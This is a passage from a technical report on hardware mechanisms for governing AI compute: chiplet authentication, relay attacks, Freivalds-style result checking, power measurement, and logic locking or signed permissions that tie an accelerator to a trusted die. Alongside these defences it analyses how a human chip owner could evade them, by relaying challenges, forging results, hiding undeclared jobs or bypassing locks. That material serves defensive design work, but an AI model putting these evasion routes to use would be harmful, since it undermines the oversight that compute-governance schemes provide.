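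*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) describes an earlier scheme that also uses multi-party computation and avoids a dedicated security chiplet. The group later reported that this scheme relies on a single verifying chiplet and adds up to 34% to a chiplet's power use. AuthenTree avoids most of that added power use by replacing the encrypted calculation with plain hashing.

For post-quantum protection, Tashdid and colleagues compare AuthenTree with PQC-HI, a 2024 protocol that uses Kyber and Dilithium, the algorithms that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On a configurable chip, the two algorithms together take about 77,000 logic units, compared with 1,740 for AuthenTree. Kyber alone takes 1,842, but it only sets up a key. Most of the logic is for Dilithium, the signature algorithm that proves identity. A trusted die could probably fit both algorithms, but a small or older compute die might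 not have room. Tashdid and colleagues report 1 to 10 milliseconds for each round, which is short for an exchange that happens only at start-up.

The newest of these schemes, from Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, ties a chiplet to one particular package. It uses a reconfigurable interposer, in which switches determine the routes between chiplets. A signal races along two almost identical routes, and tiny manufacturing differences decide which one wins. Each stable race gives one bit, and a hash of many such bits gives the interposer's fingerprint, R. During assembly, the interposer stores

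G = SHA-256(chiplet identity, chiplet signature, R, enrolment label)

At later startups, the chiplet and the interposer compute G again without revealing their secrets to each other. If someone has moved the chiplet to a different package, R will differ and the new G won't match.

InterPUF also checks for devices hidden in the routes, which makes it one of the few schemes that address exclusivity. If route A wins a race, the controller speeds up route B one switch at a time until B wins. Untouched routes should all need a similar number of switches. If most routes need about three and one needs nine, something may be adding delay to that route. The check can't detect a device that connects to the compute die somewhere other than the interposer. It also needs a kind of interposer that Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge is still mostly a research topic.

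In *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a different defence against a hostile owner, a threat they say earlier interposer defences ignored. They put switches between the chiplets to hide which wires connect to which, and only a secret key sets the switches correctly. This doesn't directly support any of the three claims, but it could make a substitute die harder to connect. A computer could quickly search the 40,320 possible arrangements of eight wires, but sixteen wires have about 21 trillion.

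### Recognising a compute die that has no cryptography

All the protocols so far need the compute die to store a secret and calculate with it. An analog or photonic die may be unable to do either. Its link to the trusted die may also carry voltages, as it does in PACE, instead of digital messages that could include an authentication tag. The trusted die then has to identify the compute die by physical properties that vary from one die to the next.

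The trusted die could measure several properties of the connection, including how it reflects an electrical pulse. A pulse produces small echoes wherever the wire's impedance, its resistance to changing signals, varies. The pattern of echoes depends on the wire, the solder connections and the circuit at the far end, so it could reveal a new die or an extra device on the link. The echoes are difficult to measure because distances inside a package are so short. An echo from the end of a 2-millimetre wire returns after about 27 picoseconds, while a trusted die running at 250 MHz has a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. The die would probably have to send the same pulse many times and sample the echo slightly later each time.

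A photonic die could provide an optical fingerprint, because small differences in the waveguides would make each die respond slightly differently to the same inputs. The trusted die would send in a known set of inputs and compare the outputs with those it recorded at assembly. An analog electronic die could be identified in a similar way by the errors of its converters. Both types already need calibration for such differences, which suggests that the fingerprints would be usable but doesn't show how reliable they would be.

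No physical measurement is exactly the same twice, so the trusted die has to tolerate some differences. Consider a 64-bit fingerprint. In the InterPUF simulations, repeated readings of one chip differed in 1.9% of bits, and readings of two different chips differed in 46%. The genuine die should therefore differ from its stored fingerprint in about one bit, and a substitute in about 30. If each bit differs independently with probability p, the probability that exactly k bits differ is

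P(k) = C(64, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁴⁻ᵏ

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64. Suppose heat and ageing raise the genuine die's error rate from 1.9% to 10%. The results depend on how many differing bits the trusted die allows:

| Differing bits allowed | New genuine die rejected | Aged genuine die rejected | Substitute accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 78% | 1.6 in a trillion |
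| 8 | 0.0003% | 19% | 7 in a billion |
| 12 | Less than 1 in a billion | 1% | 3.4 in a million |
| 16 | Less than 1 in a billion | 0.014% | 0.034% |

A limit of four works well at first but would eventually shut out most legitimate owners. With a limit of 12, a check of 10,000 aged accelerators would wrongly reject about 100. A limit of 16 reduces this to one or two, but an owner who tried 3,000 spare dies could then expect to find one that passes. The risk from an attacker who can choose among many dies is therefore much higher than the probability that any single die passes.

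A longer fingerprint should reduce both kinds of error. With 256 independent bits and a limit of 64, each error rate would fall below one in a billion. But the bits may not be independent. InterPUF's figure of 46% has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points, more than twice what 256 independent bits would produce. If that spread reflects real similarities between chips, about one pair in 600 would pass a 25% limit, however many bits the fingerprint had. This estimate is very rough because the simulation covered only five chips.

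Drift in analog memory cells can flip a bit of the fingerprint. Suppose a bit records which of two cells conducts better, and cell A starts 5% ahead of cell B. If ν in the drift formula for HERMES is 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, A loses about 14% relative to B between one minute and one day after writing, and ends up 9% behind. Averaging repeated readings doesn't help, because the change is permanent. The trusted die could update its stored fingerprint after each successful check, but an attacker with a programmable imitation could then change the fingerprint gradually.

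An imitation is a serious possibility, because the owner has years to measure the genuine die. In the InterPUF simulations, a simple machine-learning attack trained on 8,000 responses did no better than guessing. But that design scrambles its inputs and hides its raw outputs, and a bare photonic die may do neither. The trusted die could store many challenges and use each only once. A megabyte holds 65,536 pairs of 64-bit challenges and responses, enough for one check an hour for seven years. Single use would stop simple replays, but not an imitation that predicts the answer to a new challenge.

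Even a perfect fingerprint shows only that the right die was present during the check. The next activity count could still come from something else.

### Relaying

In a relay attack, the genuine die responds to the trusted die's authentication challenges while another die runs the workload. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or imitate a fingerprint. For example, the owner could leave the registered accelerator connected to the trusted die and run small jobs on it, while sending large jobs to a second accelerator by another route. All SPDM signatures and tags would be valid, and the activity counts would be accurate for the registered die but would not include the large jobs.

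A time limit on replies can help detect when the genuine die is somewhere else. Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in ordinary wiring, so a reply that arrives one nanosecond after the question is sent must come from within about 7.5 centimetres. Digital signatures are too slow for this. If a signature takes 100 microseconds and that time varies by 1%, the trusted die can't distinguish a neighbouring die from one 75 metres away.

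Distance-bounding protocols use very simple questions instead. The two dies first use a shared key to prepare two secret rows of bits. In each round, the trusted die sends a 0 or a 1, and the compute die immediately returns the next bit from the first row for a 0 or the second row for a 1. An attacker relaying the questions has no time to wait for each one, so they have to guess it and send the guess to the genuine die in advance. Half the guesses are correct, and a wrong guess still gives the right answer half the time, so the attacker passes each round with a probability of 3/4 and 64 rounds with a probability of about one in 100 million.

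This method shows only that the genuine die is nearby. That die could be in the same package, responding to queries while a hidden die does the arithmetic. The method also requires fast digital logic and a shared key, so it doesn't suit a die that can be recognised only by its fingerprint.

Fingerprint checks have a similar weakness if they use separate test wires. The owner could leave those wires on the genuine array and connect the data wires to a different one. Testing the data wires themselves at random moments during real work would make this harder, because the owner would need a switch fast enough to reconnect the genuine array whenever a test began. The switch itself might also change the link's echoes.

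Inside the package, exclusivity depends mostly on a trusted interposer that carries every connection. Even then, the compute die must have no other link, such as an optical port. The trusted die might detect work shared with accelerators outside the package if its own accelerator sends out far more intermediate results than its declared job needs. But if the owner gives entire jobs to an unregistered machine, the authenticated link carries no evidence of them.

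## Checking the work of an untrusted compute die

Authentication lets the trusted die confirm which compute die sent a result, but the result may still be wrong. An owner who wants time for a secret job could have the compute die make up results for the declared job, or calculate them at low precision, and use the time saved for the secret one. The trusted die is far too slow to redo all the work, but checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Researchers have used this to let slow, trusted chips check fast, untrusted ones.

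### Proving results to a slower chip

The closest published match is Verifiable ASICs, an idea from 2016 (an ASIC is a chip designed for one task). It is for a government or company whose trusted foundry is decades behind the best untrusted one. The untrusted foundry makes a fast prover chip, which does the calculation and proves the result is correct. The trusted foundry makes a slower verifier chip, which checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if the two chips together cost less than one trusted chip that does the whole calculation.

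The first such system was Zebra. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, present its successor, Giraffe. The calculation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by a large prime p. A check then goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the inputs, and the prover returns the outputs it claims are correct.
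2. The verifier uses random numbers to combine all the outputs into a single number, a digest.
3. The prover shows that this digest follows from a digest of the previous layer. The verifier now has a claim about that layer to check instead.
4. They repeat step 3 until they reach the inputs.
5. The verifier calculates the digest of the inputs itself and accepts the outputs if the two digests match.

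Step 3 uses the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover has to show that the values of g(a, b) = a + 2b + 3ab add up to 9 when a and b can each be 0 or 1. The prover first adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the resulting formula, 5a + 2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. It then picks a random value for a, say 4, where the formula gives 22. The prover sends g(4, b) = 14b + 4, and the verifier checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 4 and 18, add up to 22. Finally, the verifier picks b = 5, where this formula gives 74, and confirms that g(4, 5) is 74.

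If the prover falsely claimed a total of 10, it would have to send a formula other than 5a + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random a. The prover would then have to justify that wrong value too, and the verifier's own calculation at the end would almost certainly contradict it.

For N identical calculations, each d layers deep and G operations wide, the verifier accepts a wrong output with a probability below

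ε = (6d + 1) × log₂(NG) / p

If d is 20, G is 256, N is 1,024 and p is 2⁶¹ − 1, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The bound holds no matter how much computing power the prover has.

Direct execution would take d × G × N operations, or about 5.2 million. The verifier processes all the inputs and outputs, about 524,000 numbers, and does about 5,000 preparation steps. Ignoring constant factors, this is about a tenth of the work of direct execution.

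Zebra's published figures left out the preparation, on the assumption that a trusted party did it elsewhere and delivered the results on hard drives every day. Wahby and colleagues call that assumption "preposterous". Their figures for Giraffe include the prover, the verifier and the preparation. Giraffe breaks even on energy at about 30 parallel calculations, or roughly 150,000 operations at the depth and width above, and reduces energy use by a factor of about three to five on larger jobs. Manufacturing can still cost more than for a single trusted chip. All these results come from simulation and modelling, with a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, report that Zebra also needed a gap of more than two decades between the two manufacturing processes.

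A trusted die at 90 nm would narrow the gap. As a rule of thumb, the energy for an operation grows with the cube of the process dimension, so moving the verifier from 350 to 90 nm would cut its energy by a factor of about 59 and leave the prover's unchanged. If the prover used 2% as much energy as the verifier before the move, it would use more than the verifier afterwards, and a fourfold saving would shrink to less than twofold.

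For governance, it matters whether the trusted die can keep up with the accelerator and how much the proofs slow the accelerator down. Breaking even is the wrong test, because nobody plans to run the AI model on the trusted die. Giraffe does badly on both speed requirements. Its verifier uses roughly a fifth to a third of the energy that a trusted chip would need for the whole calculation, so a small die could not keep up with a modern accelerator. Its prover does about ten times the work of the original calculation even at large scale. That hardly matters when the prover's operations use very little energy compared with the verifier's, but in an AI package the prover is the expensive part. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20% with support from senior leaders.

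*SafetyNets* (2017) adapts these proofs to neural networks that use only additions and multiplications. Such networks recognised digits and speech without losing accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh estimate that this method is at least 200 times slower than running the network in a protected area of an ordinary processor. Newer proof systems may need less computation, but matrix multiplication also has a much simpler check that requires no proof from the compute die.

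### Freivalds' check

Suppose the compute die multiplies a matrix of weights W by an input vector x and returns y. The trusted die has already chosen a secret random vector r and stored the product r·W. A correct y equals Wx, so it must satisfy

r·y = (r·W)·x

This is Freivalds' check, from 1977. For example, let W have the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and let x be (5, 6). The correct y, which is W·x, is (28, 29). If r is (3, 2), the trusted die has stored r·W = (8, 17). The right side, (r·W)·x, is 8 × 5 + 17 × 6 = 142, and the left side, r·y, is 3 × 28 + 2 × 29 = 142. If the compute die returned (28, 30), the left side would be 144 and the check would fail.

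Let e be the difference between the returned y and the correct one. The answer passes only if r·e = 0. If the answer is wrong, at least one entry of e is not zero, and for any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of the matching entry makes r·e zero. So if the trusted die draws each entry of r from S equally likely values, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/S. This bound is one half when the entries are +1 or −1. Tramèr and Boneh compute modulo a prime near 16.8 million, so the bound can be as low as one in 16.8 million. Repeating the check with a second secret vector squares the bound.

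For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, computing the two sides takes 8,192 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), compared with 16.8 million for the full product. That is 2,048 times fewer, a factor equal to half the matrix's width. The factor is only 128 for one of HERMES's 256 × 256 cores and 32 for the 64 × 64 array in Mars.

The trusted die has to calculate r·W itself, which takes 16.8 million multiply-adds, but it can reuse the result until the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights in matrices of this size, it would have to store about 1.7 million numbers, or 5 megabytes at 24 bits each.

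Training changes the weights at every step, so the trusted die can't store r·W in advance. It can instead use the original form of the check, which Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) describe in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*. To check that A and B multiply to C, the trusted die multiplies each of the three matrices by a vector. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes 50 million multiply-adds instead of the 69 billion needed to recompute the product, but the trusted die has to read all three matrices every time.

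Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom, a system that divides work much as a trusted die and a compute die would. An enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, sends all the matrix products to an untrusted graphics processor and checks the results. The enclave itself calculates the nonlinear functions, which make up only about 1.5% of the work in one of the image-recognition networks they tested. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images as the enclave could alone. Without checks, the graphics processor was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so the checks reduced its speed by more than half.

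A trusted die would also have to receive all the data it checks. Suppose an accelerator does 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Checking every matrix product would take about 490 billion multiply-adds a second, or nearly 2,000 multipliers at 250 MHz. At one byte per number, the trusted die would also receive 490 gigabytes a second, about half the traffic of an NVLink connection. Much of this data normally stays inside the accelerator, so the compute die would need extra connections to send it out.

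The check also depends on keeping r secret. Engineers have long used fixed checksums, such as the sum of all the outputs, to catch accidental faults in calculations. Ji and colleagues show that such a scheme misses a fault that swaps two columns of a matrix, because every sum stays the same. A malicious die that knows r can always find an error that cancels out. In the example above, adding 2 to the first output and subtracting 3 from the second leaves r·y at 142.

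One way to prevent this is to choose r only after the compute die has committed to its answer. *VeriML* (2019) does this in a scheme that uses Freivalds' check to shrink cryptographic proofs of machine-learning results. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) does the same in a design for private computation, where a protected module freezes the claimed result before it draws the secret vector. But each new r needs a new r·W, so the trusted die gets the full saving only if it reuses r and keeps it hidden.

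Even the outcomes of the checks reveal something about r. Suppose its entries are +1 or −1, and the compute die raises one output and lowers another by the same amount. The check passes only if the two corresponding entries of r are equal. The compute die could repeat this with the first output and each of the others, and after 4,095 attempts it would have enough information to forge any answer. About half of those attempts would fail, so a trusted die that shuts the accelerator down at the first failure would reveal very little. However, honest results from an analog compute die sometimes fail the check too.

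### How noise hides errors

When the calculation uses whole numbers, an honest result matches the check exactly. Tramèr and Boneh therefore convert the weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduces accuracy by less than 0.5%. Language models usually use floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, so an honest result may differ slightly from the expected value. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets a tolerance by measuring the mismatch in honest runs and accepts any result within it.

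That scheme uses the variant from Ji and colleagues, which draws the entries of r from a normal distribution. An answer whose errors have a combined size E (the square root of the sum of their squares) passes a tolerance of T with a probability of about 2Φ(T/E) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error 100 times the tolerance therefore passes about 0.8% of the time. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so the tolerance can be tight enough to be useful.

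Analog noise is much larger. Suppose each output has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the entries of r are +1 or −1. The difference between the two sides of the check is then a sum of n random errors, with standard deviation σ√n, or 64σ for n = 4,096. The trusted die has to tolerate a difference a few times this large, say 4σ√n or 256σ, to avoid rejecting too many honest results. Scaling up r doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the error the check is meant to detect.

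A single wrong output will therefore usually go undetected if its error is below 256σ. If σ is 1% of a typical output, an output could be wrong by more than twice its typical size and still pass. Even this loose limit rejects about one correct result in 16,000. On a machine like Mars, which does a billion multiplications a second, that would be 63,000 false alarms a second, so the trusted die could respond only to an unusual rate of alarms.

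The trusted die can do better by dividing the outputs into groups and checking each group separately, but this takes more work and requires storing more vectors.

| Groups | Outputs in each group | Multiply-adds per product | Tolerance for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 256σ |
| 16 | 256 | 70,000 | 64σ |
| 64 | 64 | 266,000 | 32σ |
| 256 | 16 | 1.05 million | 16σ |
| 4,096 | 1 | 16.8 million | 4σ |

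Sixty-four groups seem a reasonable compromise, since the check still takes only about 1/63 of the work of the full multiplication. The last row amounts to redoing the full multiplication.

*Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter version of the problem, in which the noise can take any value up to a limit δ and may combine in the worst possible way. One checksum over 4,096 outputs is then guaranteed to detect a single error only if the error exceeds 8,192δ, and using 64 checksums lowers that threshold to 128δ. Such codes are meant for accidental faults, such as the stuck and shorted memory cells that *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (2026) distinguishes from ordinary noise. They rely on only a few outputs being badly wrong, so a malicious die could defeat them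 with many errors that cancel out.

An owner who wants to save time would more likely introduce small errors in every output, for example by running the declared job at lower precision. If every output is off by σ, a single check will rarely detect it, but the mismatches will have twice their normal variance, which the trusted die could detect after about 100 products. Errors of 0.1σ would raise the variance by only 1%, which would take about 320,000 products to detect, or a third of a millisecond on Mars.

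Averaging like this works only if the trusted die has an accurate figure for the compute die's normal noise. That noise may change with temperature, and analog memory cells drift. If the normal noise level can vary by 10%, the trusted die can miss added errors of almost half of σ. Digital compute dies on older processes are therefore much easier to check than analog ones.

### Recomputing samples

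The trusted die could instead recompute a few randomly chosen outputs. Each output of a 4,096 × 4,096 product takes 4,096 multiply-adds, so the trusted die can recompute two outputs with the same amount of computation as a Freivalds check. It compares each result with a single noisy number, so it can use a tolerance of 4σ instead of 256σ. The table shows how often each method would raise an alarm.

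| Error in the product | One Freivalds check | Two recomputed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One output wrong by 10σ | Less than 0.01% | 0.06% |
| One output wrong by 1,000σ | Nearly 100% | 0.06% |
| Every output wrong by σ | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Every output wrong by 10σ | 69% | Nearly 100% |

Recomputing a random sample of results is very unlikely to catch a single badly wrong output, which is the kind of error a saboteur might want. But an owner who wants to free up 10% of the accelerator's time would need the compute die to make up about 10% of its results. If made-up results clearly differ from correct ones, checking 44 random samples has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only one result in 1,000 is made up, it takes about 3,200 samples to have a 96% chance. Recomputing one output from each of those samples takes only 13 million multiply-adds, which even an old, slow die could do in well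 under a second.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a more powerful checker that could redo the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. A trusted die that only has to detect large-scale cheating could probably do so with far less computing power.

Sampling works only if the compute die can't tell in advance which results the trusted die will pick. The compute die would have to send a hash of each batch of results before learning which ones to reveal. The trusted die also needs the right inputs and weights for each sample, so it would have to keep hashes of those too. An analog array can't calculate hashes, so its digital companion die would have to do this.

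Another option is to repeat samples of the work elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun part of a declared job and report only whether it matched. The trusted die would then need to record the evidence but not recompute anything. However, the operator would have to hand over its code, which, according to the report, could be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons.

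### Correct results and undeclared work

Verifiable ASICs protects a buyer who wants correct answers. The buyer chooses the calculation and the inputs, relies on a trusted integrator to join the two chips, and has good reason to discard a result that fails the check. In chip governance, the owner chooses the job and would ignore a failed check, so the trusted die has to either stop the accelerator or deliver the failure report to the relying party.

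The owner also usually wants correct answers. A compute die could do both the declared job and a secret one correctly and still pass every check. The checks show that the hardware did at least the declared amount of work, but a limit on training requires evidence that it did no more than a certain amount. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the absence of large undeclared jobs as a separate verification goal.

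One approach is to control everything that enters and leaves the hardware, so that the results of a secret job can't get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes this for a whole data centre. Gateways, which nobody has built yet, would hash all incoming and outgoing traffic. An auditor could later pick records at random and have a separate, secure facility repeat the declared calculations. Any output that the declared jobs don't explain would be evidence of cheating.

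Some information could still leak inside legitimate outputs. Replaying a language model on different hardware doesn't always give exactly the same text, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, which is enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A single accelerator would leak only 200 bits a second and need more than 1,000 years. A trusted die that controlled all the traffic of its own package could therefore make extracting a large model through that package very slow, but an operator could still combine the leaks from many packages across a data centre.

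Secret jobs with small results are much harder to prevent, because the answer to a military or scientific question might be a single "yes". Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could send about a kilobit a day just by faking hardware failures and choosing where each interrupted response stops. They conclude that preventing such jobs requires separate evidence about how busy the hardware was.

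### Measuring power

Power measurement can provide some of that evidence, because every calculation uses energy. An accelerator that draws 650 watts for an hour uses 2.34 million joules. If each multiply-add takes at least 1 picojoule, the accelerator can't have done more than 2.34 × 10¹⁸ of them. If the trusted die has verified 2.2 × 10¹⁸ as declared work, at most 6% of the total is unexplained. Across 1,000 accelerators, that 6% could still hide as much computation as 60 accelerators running full time.

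The weak point is the figure of 1 picojoule. If the compute die needs only 0.8, it could do up to a quarter more work than it declares. A hostile designer could therefore benefit from making the die look less efficient than it is. Inspectors could test sample dies at full load, but a Trojan could waste power during the test and stop once the die was in use.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that patterns in power use could identify the type of job and reveal unusual activity. No one seems to have published how accurate this is when the owner is trying to disguise the job. An owner could, for example, add useless operations to make one job's power use resemble another's.

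Recomputation and power measurement detect different kinds of cheating. Recomputing samples can show that the compute die skipped declared work, but gives no evidence about jobs that never reach the trusted die. Power measurement covers all work powered by the measured supply, declared or not, and needs no access to the owner's code or data. However, it can't distinguish a correct calculation from a wrong one that uses the same energy.

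Power measurements are probably less informative for some photonic dies. In the heater-based layout that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues analyse, switching off all the converters and amplifiers between jobs would cut total power by only about 2%, because the heaters that hold the weights draw far more. A separate meter on the converters' supply would show their activity much more clearly, but the package designer would have to give the converters their own supply and make sure they can't draw power from anywhere else.

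## Whether the compute die works without the trusted die

Recomputed samples and power readings can expose cheating only while the trusted die is working. An owner who wants to stop its reports might cut its wires, switch off its power or remove it from the package. Whether the accelerator keeps running depends on what the trusted die supplies to it and how easily the owner can get that elsewhere.

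| What the trusted die supplies | What the compute die must contain | Could an ordinary chip replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| A permission signal | A circuit that checks the signal and stops the die without it | Yes for a plain signal, no for a signed one |
| A secret key that unlocks the circuit | Extra gates throughout the circuit, and memory for the key | Yes, once someone knows the key |
| A clock or power | Nothing new | Yes, if the owner can reach the connections |
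| Conversion, calibration or data routing | Nothing new, but it must lack these functions itself | Often, with a loss of speed and efficiency |

Permission signals and secret keys need extra circuits on the compute die, so they work only if its maker cooperates. The trusted die can supply power or convert data without any change to the compute die, so these methods are more attractive to a relying party that distrusts the maker. However, other companies already sell products that perform these functions.

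### Permission signals

The simplest permission signal is a high voltage that the trusted die holds on a wire while the accelerator is allowed to run. A gate on the compute die stops the clock when the voltage drops. The owner could replace the trusted die with a resistor that connects this wire to the power supply, which would keep the voltage high and the clock running.

A signed permission is much harder to replace. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that checks one:

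1. The circuit generates a 128-bit random number and sends it out.
2. An authority signs the number with a private key and returns the signature.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that is part of its wiring.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops the logic it controls.

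Nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop when permissions no longer arrive. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Cutting the wires therefore doesn't help the owner. Substituting an ordinary chip fails because it lacks the private key, and replaying an old signature fails because it doesn't match the new random number.

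In Petrie's design, the authority is outside the data centre. A trusted die could do the same job inside the package by checking a long-term licence from a regulator and then signing short-term permissions for the compute die. The compute die would still need a random number source, a signature checker and a counter, which a photonic die can hardly provide. The compute die's maker could also include the checker but leave it disconnected from the rest of the circuit.

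The chip industry has considered similar measures for commercial reasons. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) proposes, among other measures, activating chiplets through certificates.

Some existing accelerators might not need new silicon. Petrie and Aarne suggest a firmware update that would make an accelerator require occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and some also block a return to older versions, so the owner couldn't easily undo the update. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can still defeat these protections. The approach also needs the cooperation of the manufacturer, which has to write and sign the update.

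### Keys that unlock the circuit

Logic locking makes a circuit produce wrong outputs until it receives a secret key. Designers use it mainly against dishonest foundries. If a foundry secretly makes extra copies of a locked chip, it can't unlock them because the designer keeps the key (*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, 2020).

The designer locks a circuit by inserting gates that combine its signals with bits of the key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1, and an XNOR gate does the opposite. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives the example of a selector, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs, locked with one gate of each type. The correct key is 0 for the XOR gate and 1 for the XNOR gate. Each of the other three keys inverts at least one signal that should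 stay unchanged. A real lock might have 128 such gates and therefore about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes the usual arrangement for a locked die, in which someone loads the key into tamper-proof memory on the chip after manufacture. The die then works permanently without any other chip, so this arrangement is no use for licensing. A governance scheme would have to keep the key on the trusted die and send it to the compute die at every start. The compute die would hold the key in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

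A substitute chip would then need only the key. The inserted gates are part of the layout, so every die of that design has the same key unless the designer adds something to make the dies differ. One leaked key could therefore unlock all of them. The trusted die could encrypt the key before sending it across the link, but the compute die would need circuits to decrypt it. The key also doesn't expire, so an owner who learned it during a valid licence could keep using it after the licence ended.

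The threat model for logic locking fits governance better than those of most hardware defences. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* treats only the design house as trusted, and the foundry, the test facility and the end user as untrusted. This model would suit an accelerator from a cooperative designer who has to use a suspect foundry. If the designer is working with the owner, the lock gives no protection, because the designer chose the key.

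Logic locking has a poor security record. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have challenged most logic-locking schemes over time. *TAAL* (2019) reports that a foundry willing to tamper with the chip can defeat any lock whose key is stored on it. Moving the key to the trusted die might not solve this, because the key still has to enter the compute die to unlock it.

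Karn and colleagues propose a more thorough method. They write the circuit as a row of bits, with one bit for the type of each gate, and encrypt the row with AES. They build the circuit that the encrypted bits describe, which gives wrong outputs. A second circuit corrects those outputs when it receives the right key. In their tests, the method resisted several published attacks better than earlier schemes. But the tests used standard benchmark circuits that are far smaller than an AI accelerator, and earlier schemes also looked strong when they were new.

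Analog circuits can have locks too. An analog amplifier works properly only with the right bias, the steady voltages and currents that set its operating point. *Attack of the Genes* (2020) describes locks in which a key selects these values. In one version, a search program chooses a circuit that gives a badly wrong result for every wrong key. This would matter for AI because neural networks tolerate small errors, so an owner might accept an accelerator that works almost correctly. The paper also reports that every analog locking technique known at the time was vulnerable.

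A package designer could also lock the connection between two dies, as Talukdar and colleagues do with their hidden switches. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) proposes a similar lock, which needs a key of about n × log₂(n) bits for n wires, or 384 bits for 64 wires. If the lock is outside the compute die, the compute die's maker doesn't have to cooperate, but an owner who can rewire the package can bypass the lock.

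### Clocks and power

Most digital dies take an outside clock signal that sets the speed of their circuits. If the trusted die supplies this signal, it can slow or stop the compute die without any changes to the compute die. But clock generators are cheap standard components, so an owner who can reach the clock wire can easily substitute another clock.

A hostile foundry could also add a spare clock to the compute die. The clock could be a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches back and forth by itself. Petrie's random number generator uses a ring oscillator and needs fewer than 100 gates, so a similar loop would be hard to find among billions of transistors.

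Power is one of the few things a compute die must get from outside, however its maker has altered it, because the foundry can't hide a spare 650-watt source in it. But a small trusted die beside the accelerator could hardly carry the current, which is about 810 amps at 0.8 volts. It would have to control separate voltage regulators instead, and the owner could then take over the regulators.

An active interposer is better placed to make the compute die depend on it, because all the power can pass through it. Williams and colleagues put voltage regulators and network interfaces into the interposer of a 64-core system. The chiplets no longer contain these parts, so they can't communicate or receive properly regulated power without the interposer or something equivalent. The largest drop in supply voltage is 73.7% smaller than with a passive interposer, and the total silicon area is 18.5% smaller.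 Even with the security circuits, the system uses 3.2% less power than the unsecured version. These results come from design software, but they suggest that a package designer might accept this dependence for ordinary engineering reasons.

To run the compute die without the trusted die, an owner would have to lift it off the interposer and mount it on another one with matching contacts. Ordinary regulator chiplets could supply the power, since systems with passive interposers already use them. The work requires a packaging plant and would probably destroy some of the dies. That should deter most companies, but not a state that packages its own chips. An owner who diverts compute dies before assembly avoids having to remove them from an interposer.

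### Larger functions

A substitute for the trusted die can have a different design. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* points out that any chiplet can stand in for another if its functions include the ones the system needs. The paper's example uses two old standard chips, the 74283, which only adds, and the 74181, which does many kinds of arithmetic and logic. With the right values on five control inputs, the 74181 adds just as the 74283 does. An FPGA is much more flexible than the 74181, because its buyer can configure it to do almost any digital job.

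Assigning digital functions such as scheduling and data routing to the trusted die is therefore a weak way to make the compute die depend on it. HERMES already relies on an FPGA, which anyone can buy, to carry data between the layers of a network. To replace the trusted die, the owner would also need to know what it did, but an owner with help from the compute die's designer would know that.

Analog functions are harder to replace because they involve thousands of connections and settings that differ from die to die. Photonic accelerators depend on analog functions more than any other kind of compute die does.

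### A photonic die without its electronics

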